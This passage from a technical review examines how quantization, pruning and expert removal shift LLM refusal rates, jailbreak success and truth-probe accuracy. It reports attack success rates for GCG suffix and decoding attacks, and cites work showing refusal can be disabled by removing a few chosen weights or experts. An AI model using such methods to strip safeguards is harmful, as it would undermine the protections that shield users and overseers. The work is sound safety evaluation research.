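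| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5 3B, forced start | Llama 3.2 3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit build | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| 4-bit round-to-nearest | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Same error, opposite sign | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Same error, shuffled (three builds) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random noise of the same size (three builds) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
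| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six shuffled and random builds barely changed compliance, averaging +0.4 points in Qwen2.5 and −1.1 in Llama. Reversing the error reversed the estimated shift, though neither reversed shift was significant by itself. Scaling the error from −1 to 2 times its real size changed compliance almost linearly, with a rise of 4.6 points per unit of error in Qwen2.5 and a fall of 7.2 in Llama.

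A simple approximation explains most of this. Let Eᵢ be the error in weight i, and gᵢ the change in the compliance rate per unit of change in that weight. For small errors,

shift ≈ g₁E₁ + g₂E₂ + …

Doubling the error doubles this sum, and reversing the error reverses the sum's sign. Random errors are as likely to make the sum positive as negative, so the sum averages near zero. The approximation is imperfect, since the reversed errors had smaller effects than the real ones. In Llama, about 3 points of the shift toward refusal didn't change sign when the error did.

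Kaya measured likelihood on the original model's own replies to harmless prompts. The original weights already fit these replies very well, so errors of either sign lower the likelihood. The loss should therefore grow roughly with the square of the error, while compliance changes in proportion to the error. Half of Llama's rounding error increased the loss by only 0.005 per token, compared with 0.038 for the full error, but it already reduced compliance by 5.8 points. A developer who checked only perplexity would probably miss this drop in compliance.

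Kaya correctly concludes that both shifts depend on the specific rounding error and not just on its size. But individual random errors also had effects, which ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points in Llama, with a standard deviation of about 5. The shift from actual rounding is less than two standard deviations from the random errors' average in Llama and nearly three in Qwen2.5. Kaya also ran the full set of controls only in the two cases where a shift had already appeared, which favors unusually large values. The effect of round-to-nearest may therefore be one more draw from the same wide range as the effects of random errors.

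Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, found that a different behavior similarly depended on the pattern of the errors. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on number sequences written by a copy of the model that had been prompted to prefer pandas. The trained model named the panda as its favorite animal about 55% of the time, compared with 17% for a control. They then quantized it to 4 bits with two methods that use no calibration set and make errors of almost the same size. HQQ raised the figure to about 64%, while NF4 lowered it to about 29%. When they shuffled HQQ's errors within groups of 64 weights, the preference's margin over the control ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 times its original size.

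Both methods kept over 99% of the weight change from training, measured along its original direction, so rounding had not erased it. Models that learned the same preference from text that stated it openly were also much more stable, with a range about one-fifth as wide. Developers train refusal mostly on explicit examples, which resembles the stable case. But HQQ and NF4 gave very different results even though both are unweighted, so a difference between one GPTQ build and one round-to-nearest build would be poor evidence about the effect of weighting.

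General ability can depend on the pattern too. According to Kaya, *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?* (2024) found that quantization and artificial noise had similar effects on general performance in some model families but not in others. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion weights answered 61.8% of multiple-choice questions correctly after 4-bit rounding and 50.0% after noise of equal power. A model with 0.6 billion weights scored 35.1% after rounding and 38.6% or 33.4% after noise, depending on the random draw.

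### Weighted builds of the same models

Kaya also made AWQ and GPTQ builds in the same 4-bit format, using 128 passages of ordinary calibration text. In Qwen2.5, the AWQ build shifted by +4.8 points, about as much as round-to-nearest, and the GPTQ build was broken. In Llama, the AWQ build shifted by +1.0 points, which could be chance, and the GPTQ build shifted by −5.2 points.

These results give no evidence that weighting adds harm. Both weighted builds of Llama changed compliance less than round-to-nearest did, and the GPTQ build became more reluctant to comply. But AWQ uses only channel sizes, so the Llama GPTQ build is the only working build that uses all of H. Its 95% interval runs from −9.2 to −1.2 points, so the weighting could still have a moderate effect in either direction.

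GPTQ's shift may also come partly from ordinary rounding. In Llama's weight matrices, GPTQ's error was typically about 19% larger than round-to-nearest's, and the cosine similarity between the two errors was about 0.32. GPTQ's error therefore contains about 0.32 × 1.19 ≈ 0.38 of the round-to-nearest error. At −7.2 points per unit of that error, this shared part would produce a shift of about −2.7 points, roughly half of what Kaya observed. This estimate is rough because it applies typical values for individual matrices to the whole model.

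Other unweighted formats varied even more. MXFP4, a 4-bit format with a different set of allowed values, shifted Llama by −16.0 points and Qwen2.5 by −0.7, although it reduced likelihood more than any other working format in both models. Q4_K_M, the llama.cpp format, did not shift either model significantly.

Activations along the refusal direction did not predict which builds would change behavior. In Qwen2.5, round-to-nearest lowered the activation by 0.80 at the point where the model continued a forced reply, and the reversed error raised it by 0.13. This fits the change in behavior, but one random-noise build lowered the activation by 0.66 without making the model more compliant. In the free start, round-to-nearest lowered it by 1.42, again with no significant change in compliance.

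### Which inputs suffer most

Chang and colleagues provide further evidence that the original model determines much of the damage. They quantized four models with 7 to 70 billion weights to 3 or 4 bits and measured how much the loss rose on each of 10,000 web documents. Across 50 pairs of methods, these increases had an average correlation of 0.82, so documents with larger increases under one method usually had larger increases under the other. On average, about two-thirds of the worst-affected tenth of documents were the same for both methods.

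The agreement extends to methods without a calibration set, such as NF4. In a 12-billion-weight Mistral model at 4 bits, the correlation between NF4 and GPTQ was 0.82, compared with 0.86 between AWQ and GPTQ. In Llama 3 70B, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.96. The calibration data may explain this larger difference, but most of the pattern was still the same without it. *SPEAR* (2026) similarly reports that the error in a model's activations varies strongly between inputs under round-to-nearest, GPTQ and AWQ.

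Chang and colleagues trace the damage to the size of the original model's running state. Before each feed-forward block, the model rescales this state and shrinks some of its largest channels. Documents whose state is smaller before this step tend to have larger activations after it, which amplify the errors in the weights. In the last layer, the correlation between the state's original size and the damage from 3-bit quantization ranged from −0.58 to −0.83.

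Their results for unusual text count against the idea that quantization mainly harms whatever is rare. Documents that Llama 3 70B originally predicted poorly lost an average of 0.14 under 3-bit AWQ and 0.30 under 3-bit GPTQ, compared with 0.67 and 1.00 for documents it predicted well. Accuracy also usually fell less on questions about obscure people and things than on questions about better-known ones. But accuracy has less room to fall on questions the model already gets wrong, and unusual text doesn't necessarily use rare directions.

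Chang and colleagues did not measure refusals, and a high correlation in loss can occur even when refusals shift in opposite directions. Kaya's reversed error increased Qwen2.5's loss by 0.131 per token, close to the real error's 0.144, but moved compliance in the opposite direction. The original model may largely determine which prompts are sensitive, and the particular error may determine whether responses to them shift toward compliance or refusal.

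### Refusals lost with the weights unchanged

Models can also lose refusals when only the KV cache is rounded. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) appears to report the same experiments as *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*. The rounding scales came from the cached values themselves, so no calibration set weighted the errors.

They measure the share of original refusals that became compliance, which ignores changes in the other direction. Mistral 7B's 15.2% may therefore overstate its net loss, since the figure in Kaya's Llama example was similar, at 13%, and the net shift there was zero. Some of the other collapses are too large for this to matter. In one test, Qwen2.5 7B went from refusing 63.2% of requests to refusing none after 4-bit rounding. But its perplexity had already risen about 1,800-fold at 6 bits, so it had lost far more than its refusals.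 Llama 3.1, by contrast, lost only 1.7% of its refusals at 3 bits, although its perplexity also rose sharply.

Xu and colleagues propose that refusal depends on a few directions with unusually little energy. They compare the energy per dimension in those directions with the average over all dimensions and call the ratio α. If rounding noise is spread evenly over all directions, then

signal-to-noise ratio for refusal = α × overall signal-to-noise ratio

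With an α of 0.01, noise that is 1% as strong as the overall signal would be as strong as the refusal signal. They argue that an α between 0.001 and 0.01 would explain why some models lose refusals while perplexity barely changes. This resembles the premise that safety behavior depends on rare directions, but here the harm can occur without weighting, because ordinary noise is enough to drown out a weak signal.

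In some models, much of the loss of refusals occurs because large channels make the rounding scale coarse for all the channels that share it. When Xu and colleagues gave each channel its own scale in Mistral's most sensitive layer, the rate of lost refusals fell by 76.9%.

### The collapses in other audits

The strongest evidence that weighting causes harm remains the large loss of refusals in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds. However, Kaya did not reproduce that loss in builds of Llama 3.2 3B, and Kadadekar did not test matched perturbations.

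It is also hard to explain by weighting alone why all 11 builds refused less. If the direction of change were random for each model, all six models would change in the same direction only 1 time in 32, so a common cause is likely. But covariance weighting doesn't determine the sign of an error, as the two-weight example showed. Weighting could lower refusal in every model if the errors were large enough to wipe out the features that produce refusal, instead of shifting them slightly. A missing chat format would also lower refusal in every model, without requiring unusually large errors.

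### An experiment that would isolate the weighting

A decisive experiment would change only H and keep the model, the format and the size of the error the same. In *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) kept the rounding scales of a quantized Llama 3.2 1B and changed only which allowed value some weights took. In a 2-bit example, the new values increased the layer's error on encyclopedia text by 1.8% but reduced it on web text by 15.1%. Even within a fixed format, changing H by choosing a different sample can therefore reverse which of two sets of weights has the lower error.

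Researchers could run GPTQ on one chat model with five versions of H:

1. The identity matrix, which turns GPTQ into round-to-nearest.
2. H from encyclopedia articles.
3. H from harmless conversations in the model's chat format.
4. H from harmful requests followed by refusals, in the same chat format.
5. The energies from the encyclopedia articles, assigned to random perpendicular directions.

Comparing the harmful requests with the harmless conversations would separate the effect of harmful content from that of the chat format. The random directions would show whether uneven weighting causes damage even when it is unrelated to the text. All versions should use the same rounding scales, number of tokens and relative damping.

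GPTQ's errors would still differ in size between versions. To correct for this, researchers could also make 16-bit copies in which they scale each matrix's error to a common size, much as Kaya did with random noise. They should then measure the layers' errors on new harmful requests. If computing H from harmful requests doesn't reduce those errors, the experiment hasn't made its intended change, and equal refusal rates would be weak evidence about whether the weighting causes the loss.

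Each version needs more than one build. If builds vary as much as Kaya's random controls did in Llama, detecting a 5-point difference between two averages with 80% probability takes about 16 builds of each version. Researchers could vary the text sample and column order between builds, using the same list of orders for every version. Chang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between GPTQ builds that differed only in damping and column order, but they measured loss, which doesn't depend much on the error's sign. Making this many builds is feasible for small models, since Kaya's logged runs took about 108 hours on one Apple computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

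The tests should include harmful requests, jailbreaks, harmless requests that sound dangerous, general ability and some other rare behavior, with 8-bit builds as a baseline. Because weighting may increase or decrease refusal, researchers should compare the spread of the shifts as well as their average. If the weighting causes the loss, then at similar general ability, refusal should change more with H from ordinary text than with round-to-nearest, and less with H from harmful requests. If the size of the error causes it instead, all five versions should show about the same range of shifts.

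## Refusal and jailbreak resistance in pruned models

Pruning offers another test of whether covariance weighting harms refusal, because the common methods use different amounts of information from the calibration set. Magnitude pruning uses none, Wanda uses the size of each input channel, and SparseGPT uses all of H. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard pruning weakens refusal but leaves benchmark accuracy intact, because it removes small weights that matter to safety. Measurements of pruned models support this only in part.

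### Early comparisons with quantization

In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) compared pruning with quantization in the 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2, Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna. They pruned in a 2:4 pattern, which sets two of every four neighboring weights to zero so that graphics processors can skip them. Pruning lowered at least three scores by more than 5 points, while eight-bit quantization, which saves about as much memory, lowered every score by less than 3 points.

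Magnitude pruning lowered Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU by 19 points, its toxicity score (where higher means less toxic text) by 32 and its ethics score by 40. Wanda lowered them by 18, 32 and 32 points, and SparseGPT by 13, 10 and 15. SparseGPT, which makes the most use of H, reduced all three the least. But in Vicuna, every method raised the toxicity score, by 9 to 12 points. The toxicity and ethics scores measure whether a model writes toxic text and recognizes immoral acts, not whether it refuses harmful requests.

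In the same study by Hong and colleagues, GPTQ did worse at only 3 bits. Llama 2 Chat's toxicity score fell by about 50 points, while its MMLU accuracy fell by about 8. The model answered 80% of the toxicity prompts, compared with 10% to 60% at higher precision, despite instructions not to write toxic content. But the GPTQ model had become bad at following instructions of any kind, and its score on a general conversation test fell from 7.00 to 2.89 out of 10, compared with 6.42 for AWQ.

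Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Perplexity*, likewise found that quantization mostly preserved a model's level of bias, while pruning quickly increased it. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, reached a similar conclusion with newer models. In Llama 3.1 8B, unstructured pruning lowered the ethics score from 81.3% to 80.1% with SparseGPT and 77.2% with Wanda. The 2:4 pattern lowered it to 66.0% and 59.6% respectively, probably because it removes two weights from every group of four even when all four matter. Qwen2.5 7B's score changed by less than 2 points in every compressed version. Lin and colleagues did not test refusals either.

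### Light pruning can increase refusals

For *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) wrote 225 harmful tasks and inserted each into ten jailbreak templates, including an instruction to play an internet troll with no restrictions. They then used Wanda to remove 10%, 20% or 30% of the attention-layer weights in three 7-billion-parameter models. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 classified the replies, and anything other than a refusal counted as a successful jailbreak.

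When Hasan and colleagues pruned the attention layers of Llama 2 Chat, it refused more often as sparsity rose to 20%, with an average gain of 8.5% across five categories of task. At 30%, it refused less often than the unpruned model. Vicuna also improved at first, but Mistral, the least safe of the three, hardly changed. This pruning was very light. Attention layers hold about a third of the weights in Llama 2 7B's layers, so 20% sparsity there removes only about 7% of the total. Pruning the feed-forward layers or all layers improved safety less.

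They attribute the gain to regularization, meaning that pruning makes the model less sensitive to quirks of the input. In their analysis, the pruned model's attention was more concentrated and went less to the story around the harmful task. But the pruned model may also have become more likely to refuse anything in a jailbreak template, as Kaya's rounded Llama did. Ordinary benchmarks cannot rule this out, because they contain no harmless requests in such templates. Llama 2 Chat's scores on those benchmarks fell only slightly at 20% sparsity, from 48.3% to 47.5% on MMLU and from 19.7% to 18.2% on grade-school math.

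Two further tests add little evidence. When Hasan and colleagues put AdvBench requests into the same templates, Llama 2 Chat refused 5,699 of 5,720 before pruning, 5,706 at 20% sparsity and 5,695 at 30%, so there was almost no room for improvement. They also tried GCG, an automated search for a string that makes a model comply when added to a request. It succeeded on 4 of 10 requests against the unpruned model, and on 5, 4, 0 and 4 at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% sparsity. They report the result at 30% as significant (p = 0.03), but an exact test on the same counts gives about 0.09, and the benefit was gone at 40%.

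### Magnitude pruning and Wanda at 50% sparsity

In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) pruned much more heavily, removing half the weights from the layers of Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct. They used magnitude pruning and Wanda, and calibrated Wanda on two sets. The safety set contained harmful AdvBench requests with refusals from Llama 2 7B Chat. The other set came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and responses, with safety-related prompts filtered out.

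They tested each build on 100 other AdvBench requests in four ways. The first test used the plain requests without the chat wrapper (the markers around a user's message). The second and third used a decoding attack, which sampled five replies per request under altered settings, once with the wrapper and once without. The fourth used a suffix attack, which added strings found by GCG to the requests. The table shows the attack success rates in percent.

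| Build | Plain request, no wrapper | Decoding attack, with wrapper | Decoding attack, no wrapper | Suffix attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 16 | 0.6 | 27.0 | 9 |
| Llama 2 7B, Wanda, safety set | 17 | 0.0 | 26.0 | 13 |
| Llama 2 7B, Wanda, Alpaca | 17 | 2.2 | 31.6 | 24 |
| Llama 2 7B, magnitude | 60 | 1.0 | 49.6 | 35 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 1 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B, Wanda, safety set | 1 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 4 |
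| Llama 3 8B, Wanda, Alpaca | 4 | 11.2 | 12.0 | 13 |

Llama 3 has no magnitude-pruning result because the pruned model lost too much general ability. In Llama 2, magnitude pruning did far more harm than Wanda in three of the four tests, even when Wanda's calibration set contained no safety-related prompts. If weighting by ordinary text were the main threat to refusal, magnitude pruning should have done better than Wanda, because it doesn't use that weighting.

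The likely reason is that some channels are large on almost all text, including harmful requests. Suppose one weight is 0.1 on a channel of size 50, and another is 1 on a channel of size 1. Removing the first changes the output by 5, and removing the second by 1. Magnitude pruning removes the first weight because it is smaller, whereas Wanda keeps it. Wanda can measure the large channel's size on any text that activates it, so even a calibration set without harmful requests protects much of what the model needs to refuse them.

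Magnitude pruning also did more damage to the model's general performance. Average accuracy on five standard tests was 53.6% after magnitude pruning, compared with 61.2% after Wanda with Alpaca. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of weighting from the effect of overall damage. It shows that weighting by ordinary activations can reduce harm to safety, but not that the weighting is harmless.

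Some of the apparent compliance may also be incoherent text, because Chhabra and Khalili counted every reply without one of 15 refusal phrases as a successful attack. But the magnitude build could still refuse clearly, since the decoding attack succeeded only 1% of the time with the chat wrapper, compared with 49.6% without it. Even in the original Llama 2, leaving out the wrapper raised the rate from 0.6% to 27%. A missing chat format can therefore make attacks much more successful by itself, which is one possible explanation for the collapses in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds. In the original Llama 3, though, the wrapper made almost no difference.

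Wanda's moderate losses also suggest that ordinary pruning spares many of the weights that refusal depends on. Wei and colleagues disabled most refusals in Llama 2 7B Chat by removing less than 3% of its weights, chosen for their role in refusal. Wanda removed 50%, yet no Wanda build in the table has an attack success rate above 32%. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko address a different problem, an attacker who chooses which weights to remove. They report that their retraining reduced attack success rates by up to 90% for some attacks, but this provides little evidence about ordinary compression.

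### Calibrating on refused requests

Wanda preserved more resistance with the safety set than with Alpaca in seven of the eight comparisons, and the same amount in the eighth. In Llama 3, the suffix attack succeeded on 1% of requests before pruning, 4% after pruning with the safety set and 13% after pruning with Alpaca. General ability was slightly lower with the safety set. Average accuracy on the five standard tests was lower by 1.7 points in Llama 2 and 0.3 points in Llama 3.

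With only 100 requests, several of these differences amount to a few replies. The gap between 1% and 4% is three replies, which chance could easily explain. If the builds had answered independent samples of requests, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 4% and 13% about 4% of the time, and a gap as large as Llama 2's, between 13% and 24%, about 7% of the time. The consistent direction of the differences is more convincing than any single one, though only one build per model was made with each calibration set.

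This is nevertheless the result to expect if the argument from rare directions is right. Both calibration sets contain instructions with responses, so the difference probably comes from the harmful requests and refusals, not from using conversations instead of encyclopedia text. Wanda measures only the size of each channel, so the safety set must have helped by making some channels count more. Magnitude pruning's poor result is compatible with this benefit, because ordinary text protects the large channels that refusal shares with other behavior, and harmful requests also protect channels that ordinary text uses less.

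The benefit might be smaller on other harmful requests, because the calibration and test requests both came from AdvBench, whose blunt instructions resemble one another. GCG found the suffixes by attacking the unpruned Llama 2 and Llama 3, so an attacker who ran the search on a pruned model could probably find more effective ones.

### Changes in the refusal direction

Chhabra and Khalili computed a new refusal direction for every compressed model. In each, removing the direction made the model comply more often with harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Pruning had therefore not destroyed the refusal mechanism, but the new directions differed from the originals. Chhabra and Khalili propose that this difference is why pruned models are less safe than quantized ones.

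| Build | Llama 2 7B, cosine similarity | Llama 3 8B, cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda, safety set | 0.351 | 0.732 |
| Wanda, Alpaca | 0.539 | 0.902 |
| Magnitude | 0.337 | not reported |
| 8-bit AWQ | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| 8-bit LLM.int8() | 0.996 | 0.990 |

Their own results are evidence against this explanation. In both models, calibrating on the safety set moved the direction further than calibrating on Alpaca did, but preserved more resistance. In Llama 2, the directions in the safety-calibrated and magnitude builds were almost equally similar to the original, yet attack success rates on plain requests were 17% for the safety-calibrated build and 60% for the magnitude build. Direction similarity therefore poorly predicts which pruned build is safer.

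The similarities are also hard to interpret because pruning often changed where the best candidate direction came from. In all three pruned Llama 2 models, it came from a different token position than in the original, and in two of them it also came from a different layer. A slight change in the candidates' scores could cause such a switch. In Llama 3 with Alpaca, where the layer and position stayed the same, the similarity was 0.902. Comparing directions at the same layer and position would show how much pruning rotated them.

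Chhabra and Khalili also tried to repair the pruned models by strengthening the original refusal direction r. In one layer, they changed each matrix W that writes to the running state to

W + α r rᵀ W

with α between 0.01 and 0.02. This multiplies the output's component along r by 1 + α‖r‖² and leaves the perpendicular components unchanged. If r has a length of 10, for example, an α of 0.01 doubles the component. The calculation takes less than ten seconds, but it fills in many of the zeros in those matrices.

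For Llama 2 pruned with Alpaca calibration, the repair reduced the success of the suffix attack by 41%, from 24% to about 14%. In the magnitude-pruned model, it reduced compliance with plain requests by only 20%, from 60% to 48%, still three times the original model's rate. One reported improvement is an 18.4% fall from a rate of 1%, which is impossible with 100 single replies unless the rate is an average over several runs. Accuracy on each of the five standard tests changed by at most 2 points. Strengthening the refusal direction could also make a model refuse harmless requests, but Chhabra and Khalili did not measure this after the repair.

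### Direct evidence on SparseGPT

Among pruning methods, SparseGPT should fit the argument best, because it moves error from common directions into rare ones. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared it with Wanda on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B at 50% sparsity, using ordinary web text for calibration. The paper's safety score combines jailbreak resistance, refusal of harmful requests and avoidance of over-refusal. The table gives each score as a percentage of the original model's.

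| Model and pattern | Safety, SparseGPT | Safety, Wanda | Knowledge, SparseGPT | Knowledge, Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unstructured | 100.9 | 100.7 | 85.5 | 83.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2:4 | 99.1 | 95.7 | 67.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, unstructured | 78.3 | 76.7 | 93.4 | 90.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 2:4 | 92.3 | 89.3 | 85.2 | 82.8 |

SparseGPT kept slightly more safety than Wanda in all four cases, so using all of H and adjusting the remaining weights did no visible extra harm. The choice of model mattered far more. With unstructured SparseGPT, Llama kept its full safety score but only 47.5% of its multistep reasoning score, while Qwen kept 93.4% of its knowledge score but lost more than a fifth of its safety score. Whether pruning appears to harm safety disproportionately therefore depends on which model is tested. Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, the rank correlation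 between safety and general performance was −0.04.

A combined score can hide opposite changes. If jailbreak resistance and refusal of harmful requests each fell to 90% of the original, while the over-refusal score improved to 120%, the average would still be 100%. Qwen's higher safety under the 2:4 pattern is also odd, because this pattern did more damage to its other abilities. The weaker model may write fewer usable answers to harmful requests, and a judge may count the unusable ones as safe.

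The quantized builds in the same study give the weighting hypothesis more support. AWQ kept 98.0% of the safety score in Llama and 93.1% in Qwen, while GPTQ kept 84.4% and 86.8%. The two methods preserved knowledge almost equally well. GPTQ's fuller use of H could explain the difference in safety, but SparseGPT uses H the same way and was no worse than Wanda. With one build per method, the difference could also be ordinary variation between rounding errors.

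Von Rad and colleagues did find that calibration text strongly affected another ability, grade-school math. Calibrating on math and science questions raised the pruned Llama's accuracy from 36.9% to 55%, but similar calibration did not significantly help quantized models. Pruning may therefore fail to preserve abilities that its calibration set doesn't cover, whether or not they concern safety. A literature search found no experiment that calibrated SparseGPT on harmful requests and then measured refusals.

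### Removing experts from mixture-of-experts models

Removing whole experts from a mixture-of-experts model could make the same problem worse. Engineers who keep the experts that ordinary text activates most may delete one that is active mainly on harmful requests. Deletion removes everything that expert contributes, whereas rounding changes its weights only slightly.

A single expert can influence refusal considerably. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut and Wheeler (2026) suppressed refusal in three open models by adding a vector to their activations. Applying the change to one expert produced, on average, 78% of the full effect when they chose the best location for it and 54% when they used the location that worked best for a whole layer. The refusal signals they found also differed from those in the router's choices. How often harmful requests reach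 an expert may therefore not show how much refusal depends on it.

*SafeStart* (2026) cites several studies in which removing or steering a few experts, selected for their link to refusal, was enough to disable it. The paper itself examines a more ordinary change, using fewer experts per token to make the model faster. In its main setting, the number drops from eight to six. This can weaken refusal even though every expert remains in the model. Because the router still chooses experts separately for each token, this loss doesn't depend on a calibration set that lacks harmful requests.

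Permanently removing experts is closer to the argument from rare directions. *SafeStart* cites Szentmiklossy and colleagues (2026) as finding that static compression of mixture-of-experts models also degrades safety. To test whether the calibration text is responsible, researchers could compare models that lose the same number of experts, chosen by low use on ordinary text, by low use on text that includes harmful requests, or at random. A literature search found no such comparison. The random condition would need many pruned models, because removing a quarter of the experts at random removes any given expert only a quarter of the time, while selecting by use on ordinary text always removes the least used.

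## Honesty and truthfulness after compression

Compression could also make a model state more falsehoods. Researchers have tested for this under the names truthfulness, honesty and deception, but their tests measure different things. Suppose a user insists that the capital of Australia is Sydney. A compressed model might agree because it has lost the right answer, which is a loss of accuracy. Or it might agree even though it answers "Canberra" when asked neutrally, which is closer to what Ren and colleagues call lying. In both cases, the model's activations may still contain a signal that separates true statements from false ones, which researchers can detect with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. Compression might damage accuracy, honesty or this internal signal and leave the other two intact.

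Compression studies often use "truthfulness" to mean accuracy. *LLMCBench* (2024), for example, defines it as the ability to output correct facts despite noise, misinformation or bias.

### Scores on TruthfulQA

The usual test is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?" In its strictest multiple-choice version, MC1, the model scores a point if it gives the best answer a higher probability than every other option. In the free-form version, a judge rates whether each reply is truthful and whether it is informative.

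One research group ran both versions on compressed copies of Llama 3.1 8B. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025) tested quantization, and *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested pruning with Wanda. The 2-bit models use AQLM with further training. All figures are percentages.

| Build | MC1 | Truthful replies | Informative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
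| Original | 38.6 | 60.1 | 27.5 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 36.5 | 59.6 | 23.3 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 36.3 | 59.2 | 23.7 |
| AQLM, 2-bit, first variant | 31.9 | 59.7 | 44.2 |
| AQLM, 2-bit, second variant | 30.6 | 56.2 | 29.1 |
| Wanda, 50% sparsity | 29.2 | 55.1 | 23.7 |

Four-bit quantization lowered the MC1 score by about 2 points and the share of truthful replies by less than 1 point. These differences are small for a test of this size. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) gives a standard error of about 1.7 points for the MC1 score of a single 4-bit build of the same model. In Llama 2 13B, AWQ and GPTQ each lowered the share of truthful replies by a little over 3 points.

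Pruning did more damage. Wanda lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MC1 score by about 9 points and its rate of truthful replies by 5 points. *ACE-Compression* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compressed six models and found that pruning with SparseGPT also lowered MC1 scores.

None of these drops shows a loss of honesty, because lost knowledge would lower the scores too. Pruning with Wanda lowered Llama's MC1 score on TruthfulQA by 24%. At the same sparsity, von Rad and colleagues measured losses of 34% on MMLU and 16% on a set of hard science questions. This puts the TruthfulQA loss in the usual range for tests of knowledge. Ning and colleagues also found that pruned models lost more of their specialized knowledge about particular people and characters than of their broad academic knowledge.

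Scores for free-form answers can hide a loss of truthfulness. Ning and colleagues found that BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity to reference answers, held up better under pruning than MC1 did. They warn against reading this as better truthfulness, because the pruned models had become worse at choosing the true answer. Judge models also have trouble with TruthfulQA replies. Kadadekar's two judges agreed on 73.8% of them, compared with 91.1% of the replies to AdvBench requests. He included TruthfulQA in his safety tests but reported no change in truthfulness for individual builds.

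### Signals of truth in pruned models

*Pruning Weights but Not Truth* is mainly about the internal signal. Fu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B short true and false statements on six topics, such as the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements. Each topic also had a negated version, making twelve sets. They recorded the activation at the last token of each statement, trained probes on five topics, and tested them on the sixth.

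To choose a layer, they computed each layer's separability. This is the variance between the average activations on true and false statements, divided by the variance within each group and averaged over all dimensions. Separability peaked around layers 10 to 15 at every sparsity level, so they used layer 12. Separability changed little between 20% and 50% sparsity but fell sharply at 65%.

They used four kinds of probe:

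- Logistic regression learns a weighted sum of the activation's numbers from labeled statements.
- Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a direction that gives a statement and its opposite consistent answers, without using labels.
- The mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations on true and false statements.
- TTPD separates the direction for truth from the direction for whether a statement is affirmative or negated.

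The table shows average accuracy in percent over the twelve sets at 50% sparsity. The first number in each pair comes from calibration on ordinary web text alone, and the second from a mixture that includes text based on TruthfulQA.

| Pruning | Logistic regression | CCS | Mass-mean | TTPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1 | 82.2 | 90.2 | 93.2 |
| Wanda | 77.8 / 78.4 | 55.2 / 54.3 | 74.9 / 74.4 | 85.6 / 85.6 |
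| SWL | 77.5 / 76.9 | 54.9 / 54.0 | 74.2 / 73.9 | 84.4 / 85.1 |
| OWL | 79.9 / 79.4 | 57.3 / 58.3 | 78.0 / 78.1 | 87.8 / 87.5 |
| TPLO | 80.8 / 80.2 | 60.2 / 58.6 | 79.3 / 78.6 | 87.9 / 88.7 |

Standard Wanda pruning lowered each probe's accuracy by 8 to 27 points. After pruning, CCS did little better than guessing, while TTPD still classified 86% of statements correctly from the same model's activations. Much of the information therefore remained, but in a form that some probes could no longer use. Fu and colleagues trained every probe on the pruned model's activations. They did not test lie detectors trained on the original model, which might do worse on a pruned copy.

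The signal did not clearly weaken more than general ability did. Guessing gets about half of the statements right, and the TTPD probe's advantage over guessing fell from 43 points to 36, keeping 82% of it. The model's advantage over guessing fell from 16 points to 6 on WinoGrande, where it chooses between two ways to complete a sentence, and from 17 points to 2 on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. However, the CCS probe kept only 16% of its advantage, so the comparison depends on the choice of probe.

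Fu and colleagues tested only methods that rank weights by Wanda's score. They did not compare these with magnitude pruning or random pruning, so their results cannot show whether weighting by ordinary text harms the signal or whether removing half the weights would harm it however they were chosen.

### Moving sparsity between layers

Wanda prunes every layer equally. Fu and colleagues first tried to protect the most useful layers with a rule they call SWL, which makes each layer's sparsity proportional to one minus its share of the total separability and keeps it within a fixed distance of 50%. SWL pruned the middle layers less and the early and late ones more. With ordinary calibration text, it did slightly worse than Wanda on all four probes. One likely reason is that the signal at layer 12 depends on what the earlier layers compute.

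An existing method called OWL keeps more weights in layers with many outliers, which are weights whose Wanda score is at least several times the layer's average. Fu and colleagues set the threshold at five times the average. Their own method, TPLO, uses OWL's sparsities for the first ten layers and SWL's for the rest, then shifts them all so that the average is again 50%.

TPLO has the highest accuracy in the table for every probe, but its lead over OWL is sometimes tiny. In Llama 2 13B, OWL beat TPLO on the TTPD probe with both calibration sets. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from pruning layers with many outliers less and other layers more, which requires no information about truth.

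### TruthfulQA as calibration data

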